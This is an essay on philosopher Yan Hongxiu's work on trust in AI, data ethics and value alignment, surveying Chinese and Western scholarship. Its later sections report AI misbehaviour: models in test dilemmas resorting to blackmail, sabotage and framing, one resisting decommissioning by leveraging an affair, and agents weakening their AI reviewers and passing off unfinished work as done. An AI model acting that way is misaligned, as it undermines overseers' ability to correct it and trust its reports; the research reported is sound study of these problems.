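# Yan Hongxiu on trust in AI, data ethics and the philosophy of value alignment

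## Who is Yan Hongxiu, and how did the work begin?

Yan Hongxiu (闫宏秀) is a philosopher of technology at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who writes mainly in Chinese academic journals. Yan studies data ethics, trust in artificial intelligence (AI), and value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. Yan holds that AI ethics should be judged by the kind of trust it rests on, and that this trust has to be moral and begin and end with people. In earlier work, Yan studied how values enter technical work and who chooses them, an older and more general question in the philosophy of technology.

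### Posts, projects and publications

The public record of Yan's career is patchy. In 2019 the journal 理论探索 (Theoretical Exploration) published Yan's article on trustworthiness as a possible direction for AI ethics. Yan (2024) applied the same concern to value alignment in *基于信任视角的价值对齐探究* (On Value Alignment from the View of Trust), a ten-page article in Zhejiang Social Sciences. Its byline lists Yan in two units at Shanghai Jiao Tong, the School of History and Culture of Science and a research centre for digital futures and values. Two grants with 2023 numbers supported the article, one for a major project of the Ministry of Education and one for a project under Shanghai's plan for philosophy and social science. Yan may have led either project or only taken part.

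On 26 April 2025 Yan spoke at the Shanghai Forum about superalignment, the alignment of systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity’s Future* (2025), a news report on the session, lists Yan under the School of Marxism at Shanghai Jiao Tong. Yan may have changed schools in the months between the article and the talk, or may belong to both, but neither is confirmed.

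For historical reasons, Chinese philosophers of technology commonly work in schools of Marxism, so Yan Hongxiu's place in one is little reason to think that Yan had changed subject or taken up a political brief. Yan Ping (晏萍, a different scholar with a different surname character), for example, works in the School of Marxism at Dalian University of Technology. *负责任创新、价值设计与人工智能伦理* (Yan Ping, 2020) is an interview with the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven about responsible innovation and the design of values into technology, which are mainstream topics internationally.

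### The dialectics of nature

Chinese philosophy of technology grew out of a field called "dialectics of nature" (自然辩证法), named after Friedrich Engels's unfinished manuscripts, in which he interpreted the natural sciences through Marxist dialectics. Liu (2026), in *中国技术哲学的历史发展与现实理据* (a history of the discipline), begins the Chinese history in 1956, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a research group on dialectics of nature. A journal followed within months. Early in 1957 it printed two short pieces on method in technology, one by Qian Xuesen, the founder of engineering cybernetics, and one by Chen Changshu, whom Liu treats as the founder of the Chinese field. Chen advised philosophers to master at least one science or technology.

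The field stayed close to practical engineering. In 1960 a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology published a newspaper article that analysed the design of modular machine tools as a movement of internal contradictions. The article interested Mao Zedong, and the Party journal Red Flag reprinted it. The group wrote a sequel the next year at Mao's invitation.

Values became an explicit topic in 1983, when Chen drew up a programme for the discipline. Chen wanted philosophers to study the value of technology on three levels: economic, or how science becomes a productive force; social, including military, medical and environmental effects; and scientific, or what technology contributes to research. Chen also asked how the standard for "advanced" technology differs from the standard for "suitable" technology. This is a question about values, because the most advanced machine may be wrong for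 the people who have to run it. The discipline formally began with a national conference in Chengdu in 1985, and Chen and a colleague, Yuan Deyu, later wrote *On Technology* (1986) and *On Technological Choice* (1991).

By the 2000s the outlook had become more pessimistic. Liu surveyed a book series from Northeastern University in Shenyang, the centre of what Chinese scholars call the Northeast school. The early volumes dealt mostly with innovation, and the next batch turned to ethics and to alienation, the process by which something people made comes to dominate them or work against them. Alienation is also a keyword of Yan's 2024 article, but Liu does not mention Yan in the history, and a shared subject and vocabulary are not enough to call Yan a member of the school.

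### Value choices in a technological process

Yan earlier worked on value choice within technological processes (技术过程的价值选择). The abstract of the 2024 article does not restate that work. Other philosophers' answers to its questions show what was at issue, but they should not be credited to Yan.

Chen and Yuan gave the Chinese field its idea of a technological process. They placed technology in a chain that runs from nature through science, technology and engineering to industry, and held that it has both a natural and a social side. A machine, for example, has to obey physics, but somebody also has to want it. On this view, the study of technology covers the finished object, the steps that produced it and what people do with it.

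So people can make value choices at more than one point. In *公众人工智能价值敏感性的测度解析* (a study of how sensitive the public is to values in AI), Zhang, Zhou and Zheng name design, development, production and use. They start from value-sensitive design, Batya Friedman's method for getting designers to work out whose values a product affects while they can still change the product.

Scholars disagree about how much weight to give the design stage. Wang, in *从分野到会通* (From Divergence to Convergence), traces the disagreement partly to language. The English word "engineering" suggests engineers and what they design, so some researchers study how values get embedded in a design and what an engineer's professional ethics require. The Chinese word *gongcheng* (工程) suggests a whole project, such as a dam or a railway, and researchers who start from that meaning study values throughout the project's life and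 treat the ethics as collective. The difference affects who is responsible. A designer can answer for values set at the design stage, but if values keep forming through construction, management and use, responsibility is spread over many people, and it can become impossible to hold anyone in particular responsible.

Designers may not be the ones who choose the values. In *芬伯格的技术价值观理论解析*, Jing and Chen describe the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's argument that the values of dominant groups are built into "technical codes", the rules and standards that look purely technical to the people who follow them. In Feenberg's view, an engineer who follows the standard makes a value choice without noticing it, because someone else made it earlier. His remedy was to democratise technology.

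Democracy here would need a public with views on the matter, and Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of those views. Transparency came first among the values that people were sensitive to in AI, followed by fair algorithms, job security and clear responsibility. Information security and ecological damage drew little concern. Sensitivity differed significantly with age and education, but not with gender or occupation, so the public doesn't share one ranking of values. A low score for information security is also a poor reason for a designer to neglect it, since people may care little about a risk because they haven't encountered it yet.

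### Is technology neutral?

All of this assumes that technology carries values, which some philosophers deny. Lekka-Kowalik (2021), in *Technology Analysis and the Need of a Value Framework*, gives two of their arguments. One is that artefacts are not agents, so it makes no sense to ascribe values to them. The other is that people can use the same artefact for good or bad ends, so the good or bad lies in the use. The dispute concerns moral and social values; both sides accept that a machine can be efficient or cheap.

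Both arguments are partly right. A knife is not guilty of anything, and the person who holds it decides what to cut. But a design that leaves its use open can still make some uses easier than others, and saying that it favours some outcomes does not require treating the object as an agent. People who sleep rough cannot lie down on a bench with armrests every half metre, even though the bench has no intentions towards them.

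The best-developed case for value-ladenness among these works is by the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto. Niiniluoto (2024), in *Assessing Value-Laden Technology*, starts from what tools do: they open up new possibilities of action, and so increase people's freedom to do things. That increase may be good or bad relative to human values, and it usually brings side effects that nobody intended. Niiniluoto concludes that effectiveness and profit, the usual tests of good technology, are too few, and proposes a formula for technology assessment:

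TA = 6E + S

The six Es are effectiveness, economy, esthetics, ergonomy (the health of the user or worker), ecology and ethics. S stands for social impact. The formula is more a checklist than an equation, since it has no weights and gives no way to decide between, say, economy and ethics when they conflict.

Niiniluoto also insists on distinguishing facts from values, which some sociologists of technology reject. Once a factory has built a car, its colour and horsepower are objective facts, even though people chose them. Whether it is a good car depends on the criteria someone applies. This is sensible, but it leaves "value-laden" with two meanings. In the weaker sense, people can assess a technology by their values, which someone who believes technology is neutral could accept. In the stronger sense, the makers' values have shaped the technology so that it favours some outcomes over others.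 Feenberg's technical codes and Friedman's design method both depend on the stronger sense, as does any attempt to build human values into an AI system.

Another way to deny that anyone chooses is to hold that technology develops by a logic of its own. Niiniluoto cites Jacques Ellul for the nightmarish version of this view and Langdon Winner for a milder one. He replies by examining the form of a technical recommendation, which he takes from Georg Henrik von Wright: if you want A, and believe you are in situation B, then you ought to do X. Research can establish that X brings about A in situation B, but not that you should want A. Someone who says a country "must" automate has left out the goal, which makes a recommendation that depends on a value judgment sound like a necessity. People can therefore refuse. Niiniluoto grants that they cannot steer technology at will, because it is also a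 social system with coercive power, which people experience when they refuse to own a smartphone.

A video doorbell illustrates this, though the example comes from none of these authors. At the design stage, the company decides how much of the street the camera films and whether it records by default, which sets the caller's privacy against the householder's security. In production, it chooses a cheaper chip that will stop receiving security updates after three years, trading the buyer's later safety for a lower price now. The householder then mounts the doorbell so that it films the neighbour's front door. The fault is only partly the householder's, although a defender of neutrality would point to this last step and blame the user. The company chose the lens and the default, and the neighbour, who has the most to lose, had no choice at any stage.

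### Alignment, reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Value alignment (价值对齐) is the most ambitious form of value choice for AI. Gan and Peng (2025), in *人工智能价值对齐的目标* (The Goal of AI Value Alignment), define it as ensuring that AI agents pursue values consistent with those that people pursue. They add that developers must build it in from the start and cannot add it later, which puts them firmly among those who locate values at the design stage. In a 2024 abstract, Yan treats alignment as something that unfolds over time and makes demands on people as it does, which sounds more like the process view.

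Yan approaches alignment through trust, and the word needs some care because three different things travel under it.

Relying on something means depending on it because one expects it to perform. Reliance involves no moral expectation. A driver whose car will not start is annoyed, but the car has not wronged anyone. Wang and Liu hold in *人机“信任”何以可能？* (How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?) that what people call trust in AI is essentially this kind of reliance.

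Trust (信任) is dependence on another. On many philosophical accounts it includes moral expectations, so the other can betray as well as disappoint. The legal scholar Huang Weiwen observes that society increasingly depends on algorithms without trusting them to the same degree. In *算法信任的法律性质* (The Legal Nature of Algorithmic Trust), Huang (2025) argues that the law should protect a relation between an algorithm's provider and its user, not a feeling in the user's mind.

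Trustworthiness (可信任) refers to the qualities that make a person, institution or system deserve trust. People can trust something that doesn't deserve it or distrust something that does. He Li (2023), in *人工智能可以作为置信对象吗?* (Can Artificial Intelligence Serve as Trustee?), thinks the debate about AI has wrongly been modelled on the person who trusts, and proposes starting from the qualities of the system. Policy language also tends to focus on trustworthiness. Sutrop recounts in *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* that the European Commission's expert group issued guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, reasoning that people will get the full benefit of the technology only if they can trust it.

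The householder with the video doorbell relies on it to ring. If the householder also trusts in the moral sense, that trust is most naturally in the company that holds the recordings. Whether the company deserves it depends on choices the company made long before the sale and may still be making. The neighbour depends on the same choices without having trusted anybody. An AI system that advises or decides puts far more people in the neighbour's position. The question behind Yan's early work, of how values got into the technology and who answers for them, is a practical one for those people.

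## Why does Yan put trust at the centre of data and AI ethics?

Data ethics deals with the moral questions of collecting, processing and using data. One of the hardest is who is responsible for a harm when many people have handled the data. For example, a hospital might use a tool that flags possible tumours in chest scans. Another hospital made the training scans years ago to treat its own patients. A contractor labelled them, a software company used them to train a model, and a second company built the model into a product. A doctor looks at the output for a few seconds and signs a report. If the report is wrong and a patient goes untreated, everyone involved can truthfully say that their part was small.

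Wang and Liu's 2026 article on human–machine trust brings together several accounts of how responsibility disappears in such a chain. In the 1990s, Helen Nissenbaum described harms that many people contribute to but no one person causes alone, so blame is spread too thinly to trace. Andreas Matthias added in 2004 that a system that keeps learning can behave in ways its makers could not have predicted. The makers then lack the control that would make it fair to blame them, which Matthias called a "responsibility gap". Some people also exploit the confusion by blaming the technology for their own decisions, which philosophers call "agency laundering".

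Yan's principle that trust must be moral and begin and end with people also applies to the scans, though this illustration is not Yan's own. The patients whose scans trained the tool cannot supervise what happens to those scans. A consent form covers the uses somebody had thought of when the patient signed it. For any other use, the patient depends on the discretion of strangers. Rules and audits narrow that discretion but never remove it, so it matters a great deal whether the people holding the data think they owe the patient anything.

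But trust can only be part of the answer, because asking patients to trust the chain doesn't help them if nobody in it will take responsibility for a mistake.

### The argument of 2019

Yan published two articles on the subject in 2019, *用信任解码人工智能伦理* (Decoding AI Ethics with Trust) and *可信任：人工智能伦理未来图景的一种有效描绘*. The second presents trustworthiness as an effective depiction of the future of AI ethics. By 2023 Yan had moved on to how to shape trust in responsible AI "from idea to practice", a phrase from a third title.

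The longer of the 2019 titles uses the word for "trustworthy" (可信任) rather than the word for "trust" (信任). Trustworthiness is the better goal for AI ethics. If the goal were only trust, a company could meet it with a friendly voice and good advertising, even if it didn't deserve that trust.

"Depiction of the future" can mean two things. As a prediction that AI ethics would organise itself around trustworthiness, it has held up well. The European Commission's expert group published its guidelines for trustworthy AI in the same year, and by 2023 He Li could describe building such AI as a global consensus, while noting that philosophers still disputed whether the concept made sense. As a recommendation that AI ethics *should* organise itself this way, it needs an argument. One can be put together as follows, with the steps that are a reconstruction marked as such:

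1. People increasingly depend on AI systems that they cannot check for themselves. (Reconstruction.)
2. People who depend on something they cannot check need grounds for thinking that it deserves their dependence. (Reconstruction.)
3. Those grounds include how the people behind the system will treat those who depend on it, as well as how well it performs. (Reconstruction.)
4. The trust that matters for AI ethics is therefore moral, and begins and ends with people. (Yan's general position.)
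5. So trustworthiness is an effective way to depict the future of AI ethics. (The claim in Yan's title.)

On this reading, the people who make, sell and run the system are the ones who have to deserve trust, and the system matters because they affect others through it.

The last step is the weakest. Someone could accept the first four and still doubt that "trustworthiness" adds anything to a list of more definite demands, such as safety, fairness, privacy and honesty. If a trustworthy hospital tool is just one that meets all of those demands, the word is a convenient label for the list. The best reply is probably that a list covers only the problems somebody has foreseen. A company that deserves trust will also tell its customers about a fault that no rule requires it to disclose. This willingness is a trait of the company, and it's hard to write into a specification.

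### Can anyone trust a machine?

A more basic objection is that people only rely on machines and cannot trust them, so that an ethics built on trust in AI starts from a mistake. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sets out the dispute precisely. Chen treats trust as a relation with four terms: A trusts B to perform an action φ that serves a goal G. On the simplest theory, A trusts B when

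m ≥ n

where m is the probability, in A's estimate, that B will do φ, and n is the lowest probability at which A is willing to take the risk. A surgeon and a piece of software can both pass this test.

The sceptic replies that the test describes reliance. Chen uses Margaret Walker's distinction between expecting *that* someone will do something and expecting it *of* them. I may expect that my neighbour will park badly, but I expect it of my doctor that she will tell me the truth, and I will resent it if she lies. A driver expects only *that* the car will start.

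Wang and Liu side with the sceptic. They first consider Maj Tuomela and Solveig Hofmann, who analysed trust as a chain of conditions that a computer program could simulate. On this account, A trusts B to do something if A believes that B is able to do it, that a social norm requires it and that B willingly accepts the norm. But a program that simulates A's side still needs a B who can accept a norm, and the hospital tool cannot. Wang and Liu then consider Mariarosaria Taddeo's "e-trust", which rests on transparency, reliability and evidence that people can verify. They counter with Annette Baier's example of an accurate clock, which people rely on without crediting it with goodwill. Electronic systems have no goodwill either, so in Wang and Liu's view e-trust is only reliance.

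Chen thinks the sceptic gives up too early. People now build AI systems into their plans so deeply that a failure leaves them exposed and more likely to feel betrayed. Chen concedes that exposure is not enough, since a tornado also leaves people exposed and no one resents it. Chen therefore adds that AI systems have "derived intentionality", meaning that their directedness towards goals comes from the people who design and use them. This seems right, but it supports trust in machines less than Chen hopes, because a patient who feels betrayed then has good reason to look for the people who gave the system its purposes.

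Evidence about people's attitudes will not settle the matter either. The psychologists Song and Hu (2026), in *工具-价值双维驱动下的人机信任演化机制*, divide human trust in AI into instrumental trust and value trust, and have developed a scale to measure both. Even if the scale shows that many users have value trust in AI, those users may be making a mistake, much like someone who feels betrayed by a clock.

Yan's principle is compatible with the objection's point about machines, because if trust begins and ends with people, nobody has to show that software has goodwill. The drawback is that "trustworthy AI" then becomes shorthand for trustworthy people with a reliable product. But the shorthand is useful, because talking only about reliability leaves those people out. According to the University of Passau's *Eine Frage des Vertrauens*, Karoline Reinhardt made a similar point in a lecture, arguing that retreating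 to reliability is not an adequate response to the problem and that trust also has to be understood as a political emotion.

The law offers a possible model for the human relation. Huang wants the law to protect the relation between provider and user, which is a special form of entrustment. This model would fit the hospital and its supplier well, but it fits the patient badly because the patient does not use the tool and may not know it exists.

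### Right 95 times in 100

Suppose the supplier advertises that the scan reader is right 95 times in 100. (The numbers in this example are invented.) In Chen's terms, this figure gives the hospital its m. The hospital still has to choose n, and the sensible choice depends on the alternative. It has a case for relying on the tool if its own doctors are right 92 times in 100, but not if they are right 98 times.

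The figure is incomplete even as a guide to reliance. If 100 of 2,000 scans show a tumour, a useless tool that calls every scan clear will be right 1,900 times, or 95 times in 100, but will miss every tumour. A good tool might find 95 of the tumours and raise false alarms for 95 of the 1,900 healthy patients. It would also make 100 mistakes, so the two tools would have the same score. The mistakes may also fall on one group. If 10 in every 100 patients are scanned on an older machine, and all five mistakes are on their scans, the tool is right for only half of them.

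The supplier could fix all this by publishing separate rates for missed tumours and false alarms, broken down by scanner and type of patient. The hospital would then know quite well when to rely on the tool, but not who was responsible for the five mistakes. The supplier might have known about the older scanners and kept quiet. The hospital might have used the tool on children when the manual restricted it to adults, or the doctor might have ignored a warning that the model was uncertain. And some scans are so ambiguous that any careful reader would have got them wrong. All of these mistakes count the same in an accuracy figure. A patient would resent the first three kinds but probably not the last, and that is how trust differs from reliance in practice.

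In the ambiguous case nobody deserves blame, but someone still has to tell the patient, arrange treatment and perhaps pay compensation. "Who is responsible?" therefore covers at least two questions, who did wrong and who has to put it right. A hospital can settle the second before anything goes wrong.

### False security and human control

Wang and Liu argue that reliance on AI easily turns into a false sense of security, in which users believe a system is more dependable than it is. In their view, this happens because users cannot see how the system reaches its results or where it is likely to fail, and because a long run of accurate results makes them less watchful. Designers also add friendly voices and displays of sympathy, which draw out feelings that people normally keep for each other.

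We can illustrate the first cause with a tool that makes five mistakes in every 100 scans. A doctor who checks carefully might catch four of them, so one gets through. If months of good results make her careless and she catches only one, four get through. A less accurate tool that makes ten mistakes would let through only two if it kept her alert enough to catch eight. A hospital that buys the more accurate tool could therefore leave more patients untreated.

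As a remedy, Wang and Liu propose "meaningful human control", a theory that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in the debate over autonomous weapons. It does not require a person to steer the system from moment to moment. It sets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour has to respond to the moral reasons of the people involved.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands both the technology and its moral significance.

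For the scan reader, tracking would mean that the designers decide in advance where the tool can and should not operate. The tool would show how uncertain each reading is and come with a plain account of which patients its training data left out. Tracing would mean keeping records of the data, the model version and each use of the tool, so that investigators can later find out who made the decision that mattered.

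Records alone could make things worse for the doctor, because her name is on the report. Wang and Liu guard against this with a rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues, under which nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority and ability to control, and nobody should have more authority than ability. A doctor with ten seconds per scan has the authority to overrule the tool but not the ability to do it well, so under this rule much of the responsibility moves to whoever set her schedule.

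This is a good account of responsibility, and much more practical than a general appeal to trust. It's less clear that it supports Wang and Liu's conclusion that human control turns human–machine trust from mere reliance into a moral relation. Better records and warnings don't give the tool goodwill, and Wang and Liu's own argument against trust in machines was that machines have none. Human control can produce well-informed reliance on the tool, together with trust in the people who answer for it. That is very close to Yan's position, although Wang and Liu do not cite Yan. Yan's principle gives a reason to look for the people behind the machine, and tracing is a way to find them.

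### When the machine "trusts" the person

Some psychologists take the opposite approach and treat trust as mutual. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *通用人工智能时代的人与AI信任*, describe a person and an AI system as equal parties who adjust their trust in each other as they see results. They cite Yan's article on decoding AI ethics with trust, but treating the two parties as equals is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust begins and ends with people.

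Xie and Zhou (2025), in *新型人机关系下的人机双向信任*, divide the process of trust between humans and machines into three stages. Each side starts with a general disposition to trust, forms a perception of the other as they interact, and then acts by handing over a task or taking advice. Their main addition is the feeling of *being* trusted. In an experiment they report, people whose suggestion a machine rejected felt that it did not trust them and became less willing to use it.

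Xie and Zhou leave open whether AI really trusts anyone, and the measurements can be made whether or not it does. In one study, researchers scored players of a virtual supermarket game on how many items they found, how willing they were to cooperate and how often they lied to the AI. They took the combined score as the AI's trust in the player. Xie and Zhou interpret Tesla's safety score for drivers in a similar way, since it counts things like hard braking and sharp turns. Both scores estimate how reliable the human is, which is Chen's m with the human in the place of B. The sceptic's objection applies here too, because a car cannot trust a driver if it is unable to resent a bad one.

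These judgements still affect people, which makes them a matter for data ethics. In *技术如何“信任”人*, Li and Du (2022) study automated risk control, where a system decides from data whom to trust and whom to suspect. They treat this as a question of justice and hold that such a system must at least be able to doubt people *reasonably*. Someone wrongly marked as a risk has suffered more than an inaccurate prediction, and on Yan's principle should be able to find a person who will take responsibility for it.

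The principle gives less help when a machine correctly identifies a person's judgement as unreliable. Suppose the hospital's scan reader records each doctor's decisions and detects that one of them is usually wrong when he overrules it. The supplier could program it to refuse his corrections. Yan's principle requires that some person answer for that refusal, but it does not settle whether the tool should be able to refuse. If it can, some patients will be better off, but the doctor will lose the authority that made him responsible for them.

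## Can human values be built into AI, on Yan's account?

Yan thinks human values can be built into AI, on conditions that people mostly have to meet. In *Is Value Alignment "the Only Road" to Future for Humanity?*, Yan and Li (2024) describe alignment as a road humanity has to take. They see it as the foundation for governing AI and managing its risks, and warn against abandoning it because of mistaken assumptions. But they hold that the baseline for alignment must be protecting what makes humans human (人之为人). If technology sets the baseline instead, they expect people to fall into "techno-catastrophism", presumably the belief that technology is bound to end in disaster. They may mean that people who measure themselves by what machines do well will keep falling short.

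*On Value Alignment from the View of Trust* (Yan, 2024) gives the conditions in more detail. The abstract mostly lists demands that technological development makes on human beings, not on machines, and offers little argument for them, so the reasons and examples below are a reconstruction except where they name Yan. Yan asks what people have to sort out among themselves, whereas an engineer told that a model is misaligned will usually ask what to change in the model.

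Yan describes people as a "species-being" (类存在), a term from Marx's 1844 manuscripts, in which Marx also developed his idea of alienation.

### What Yan asks of people

Suppose a city council buys an AI system to rank applicants for social housing and wants it aligned with human values. Yan first wants people to clarify how cooperation, trust and alignment relate, both logically and morally. Alignment doesn't have to come first, followed by trust and then cooperation. Rival airlines cooperate through air traffic control without trusting each other much, and an applicant can trust a housing officer whose politics she dislikes. Alignment doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If two applicants wanted the same flat and each had an AI agent perfectly aligned with their own wishes, the agents would compete for it.

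Yan also asks what it is about humans that gives them values, and the answer determines what the system should be aligned with. If values are just preferences, the system can learn them from the officers' past decisions, including a habit of putting single men last. If values are things people can give reasons for and revise, past decisions are only evidence of them, and sometimes bad evidence. The second view seems right, because officers who saw the pattern might well be ashamed of it.

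The next demand is to examine the logic of technological trust and how much weight it should bear. In the housing case, we could write the final score of an applicant as

score = w × (system's rating) + (1 − w) × (officer's rating)

where w is the weight on the technology, between 0 and 1. Yan gives no such formula. It helps to show that the official weight and the real one can differ. The council may announce that officers always have the last word, which sounds like a w near 0. But an officer with 200 files to clear by Friday will accept nearly every ranking, and then the real w is close to 1.

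The English abstract next calls for attention to "antitrust", a confusing translation, since antitrust law deals with monopolies. The Chinese phrase (信任的反面) means the opposite or reverse side of trust, which could be distrust or the betrayal that trust makes possible. Distrust is useful in the housing case, because applicants who suspect the ranking ask for explanations and file appeals, and some appeals uncover mistakes. A council that set out to raise trust in the system might lose those warnings, and fewer complaints could also mean that people have given up.

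### Non-moral and alienated alignment

Yan warns of "non-moral phenomena" in alignment, where the English abstract uses the word "immoral". Either word can describe a system successfully aligned with bad values, such as a landlord's wish to keep certain families out. "Non-moral" also covers a system that behaves well, but not for moral reasons.

There is now some evidence that reasons matter in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude, the US company Anthropic's AI model, in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

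Teaching reasons worked much better than teaching conduct alone, but this doesn't show that the model acts from moral motives, because a model can learn to produce good reasons as text. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models they had trained on Anthropic's values answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. They take this as a sign that the model has not fully taken on the character they tried to teach.

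Alienated alignment is harder to see, and it's probably the most useful idea in Yan's abstract. In the housing office, people might build a system to serve their idea of need and then slowly adopt the system's definition instead. Officers learn to record what it scores, and applicants learn to describe their lives in its categories. After a few years the officers and the system agree almost perfectly, and a test that measures only agreement will show excellent alignment, even though the people changed more than the system did. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun and Wang raise a similar worry about values flowing from AI back to people, which they call "reverse value alignment".

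This is one reason to protect trust between people, which Yan also demands. Yan wants to avoid "one-dimensional" trust as well. The Chinese term, 单向度, also appears in the Chinese title of *One-Dimensional Man*, Herbert Marcuse's 1964 book about how advanced industrial society absorbs criticism of itself. One-dimensional trust would be trust based only on performance. An applicant who once argued her case with an officer could learn whether he was fair and would stand up for her. If he now tells her that the computer decided, she learns nothing about him, even if the computer was right.

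### Calibration and the trust chain

Yan concludes that people should use trust based on morality to calibrate alignment, which means treating moral trust as the standard and adjusting alignment to meet it. Researchers who study automation usually talk about calibrating *trust*, with the system's performance as the standard, so that users trust a system as far as its reliability warrants. On Yan's account, the council's system might pass every technical test and still fall short, for instance if the council uses it to avoid explaining its decisions.

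Yan also wants people to be the starting point and the "landing point" (落脚点) of the human–machine trust chain. The English abstract puts humans at the "core" of the chain, which loses some of the meaning of the Chinese phrase, a stock expression for what an effort starts from and what it is ultimately for. On this reading, the chain starts with the people who decide what the system should do and ends with the people whose lives the system affects. If people can only rely on machines, not trust them, as the sceptics hold, the moral trust in the chain is placed in people.

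This gives people a good deal of agency, but it also requires work from them. Like the doctor with the scan reader, somebody at the council needs the authority and the ability to overrule the system, change its purpose or switch it off. An official whose only job is to approve the output would be at the start of the chain in name only.

The weak point is the middle of the chain. Suppose there are five links between the council's decision and the applicant, and each holds 95 times in 100, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds about 77 times in 100, since 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. Having good people at both ends doesn't change this, and more of the middle links now consist of machines checking machines. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI agents that set up other AI agents to review their work and sometimes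 wrote instructions that made the reviews much less critical. A person who reads the resulting favourable review at the end of the chain is in the right place on Yan's account, but is badly informed.

### Superalignment as an alliance

Yan discussed more capable systems in the 2025 talk at the Shanghai Forum. Fudan University reported its title as "The Puzzle of Superalignment: A Dynamic Alliance Instead of a Rigid Equation". Yan asked how people should align with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) and how far the alignment should go. Yan also identified four ways alignment fails. The news report gives only their names, so the explanations here follow the usual technical meanings.

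"Defects of training models" most likely means flaws or gaps in the training itself, as in the blackmail cases. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. The blackmail tests put it in charge of an email account, and Kutasov and colleagues think this gap in training was largely responsible for its behaviour there.

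In "reward deception", which engineers more often call reward hacking, a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Redwood Research describes AI systems that write up unfinished work so persuasively that reviewers accept it as done. This has occasionally worked even on reviewers told to look for exactly this kind of cheating. If a developer rewards such a write-up, the system learns to produce more like it.

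An AI system can generalise its goal wrongly even when the reward is correct. Suppose developers train a delivery robot to bring parcels to reception, and in every training building reception is next to the lift. The robot may learn to take parcels to the lift instead, and nobody will notice until it works in a building where the two are far apart. More training in the same buildings would not reveal the problem, because both goals earn the same reward there.

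Instrumental convergence is the idea that some means, such as getting money and avoiding shutdown, serve almost any goal. A system can therefore resist being switched off without valuing its own survival. In one of the blackmail tests, the model's goal was to serve American interests. It reasoned that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve them, so it should use an executive's affair as leverage.

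AI safety researchers had been discussing all four problems for years, but Yan adds the contrast in the title. The "rigid equation" is presumably the idea that developers can set the AI's values equal to human values and be finished. The four problems count against this idea. Training defects and wrong generalisation mean that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a system has learned, and reward deception means that the behaviour itself may not be as good as it looks. Instrumental convergence makes small errors serious, since a system with a slightly wrong goal may have reason to resist correction. Human values also change, as the housing officers showed.

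Yan had used the word "alliance" a year earlier, when Yan and Li called the search for a baseline for the human–machine alliance an unavoidable question for the philosophy of technology. Allies keep separate interests and review their agreement as things change, so an alliance is a better picture of alignment than an equation. The idea sounds close to the "value symbiosis" that Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes in place of alignment.

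The idea of an alliance still has a serious problem. Alliances usually hold because each side can leave or hit back, but superalignment deals with cases where one side is much more capable than the other. A weaker partner that can't leave depends on the stronger one's goodwill, and people don't know how to secure that in a machine. Yan's principle that people are the start and end of the chain would make this a lopsided alliance in which people keep the final say. That is probably safer, but it needs a way to enforce the final say, which calling it an alliance doesn't provide.

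No paper by Yan from 2025 or 2026 that develops the idea has come to light, though Chinese journal articles can be hard to find outside paid databases. Yan did stay involved in the subject, and is listed as an adviser in the front matter of a report on superintelligence. A Fudan research centre released the report at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, as it announced in CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026). Yang Qingfeng of Fudan led the writing, so the report's conclusions are not evidence of Yan's own views.

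### Does moral trust presuppose shared values?

The main objections below to Yan's standard don't come from any published critic. First, the standard looks circular. Moral trust seems to require the shared values that alignment is supposed to secure, because I can hardly trust someone morally if I think they care about nothing that I care about. If people need moral trust to judge alignment, but need alignment before they can have moral trust, they can't start with either.

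The circularity is a real problem if the argument depends on people's trust in machines. It's much less of one if it depends on trust between people, as Yan's chain suggests. A patient can trust a doctor of another religion without agreeing with her about God or the good life. He needs her to be honest, keep her promises and not exploit him. These norms are minimal enough for people with very different values to share, and they don't require anyone to align an AI system first.

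But thin norms settle fewer questions. Everyone at the council may be honest and still disagree about whether a family that has waited six years should come before one that became homeless last week. Applicants who trust the council can expect it to decide in good faith and explain itself. But the system has to put one family first, and trust doesn't help the developers choose which.

### Whose morality?

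Speaking of humanity as a species-being makes this problem harder to see. In *Value alignment is a pseudo concept*, Wang, a researcher at the Chinese technology company Tencent, objects that humanity is not a single subject. If Wang is right, the instruction to align AI with human values is incomplete.

Developers align AI with different values. Hu and Yan (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Value Alignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (this Yan is Yan Jiaqi, not Yan Hongxiu), had an American model, GPT-4 Turbo, and a Chinese one, Baidu's Ernie 4.0, write 720 commentaries on 120 major international news stories. The models' built-in values differed markedly. The Chinese model was closer to the values the Chinese mainstream promotes, while the American model was better at adopting values the researchers assigned. Both models are now old, but the result shows that "aligned" meant different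 things in the two countries.

The text that developers train a model on can affect its values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how they should behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if their specifications differed. Whoever writes the specification therefore has a great deal of power. For Claude, this is mostly Anthropic, which publishes its intentions for the model's values in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Several Claude models are among the listed authors, which complicates the idea of a trust chain that begins with people.

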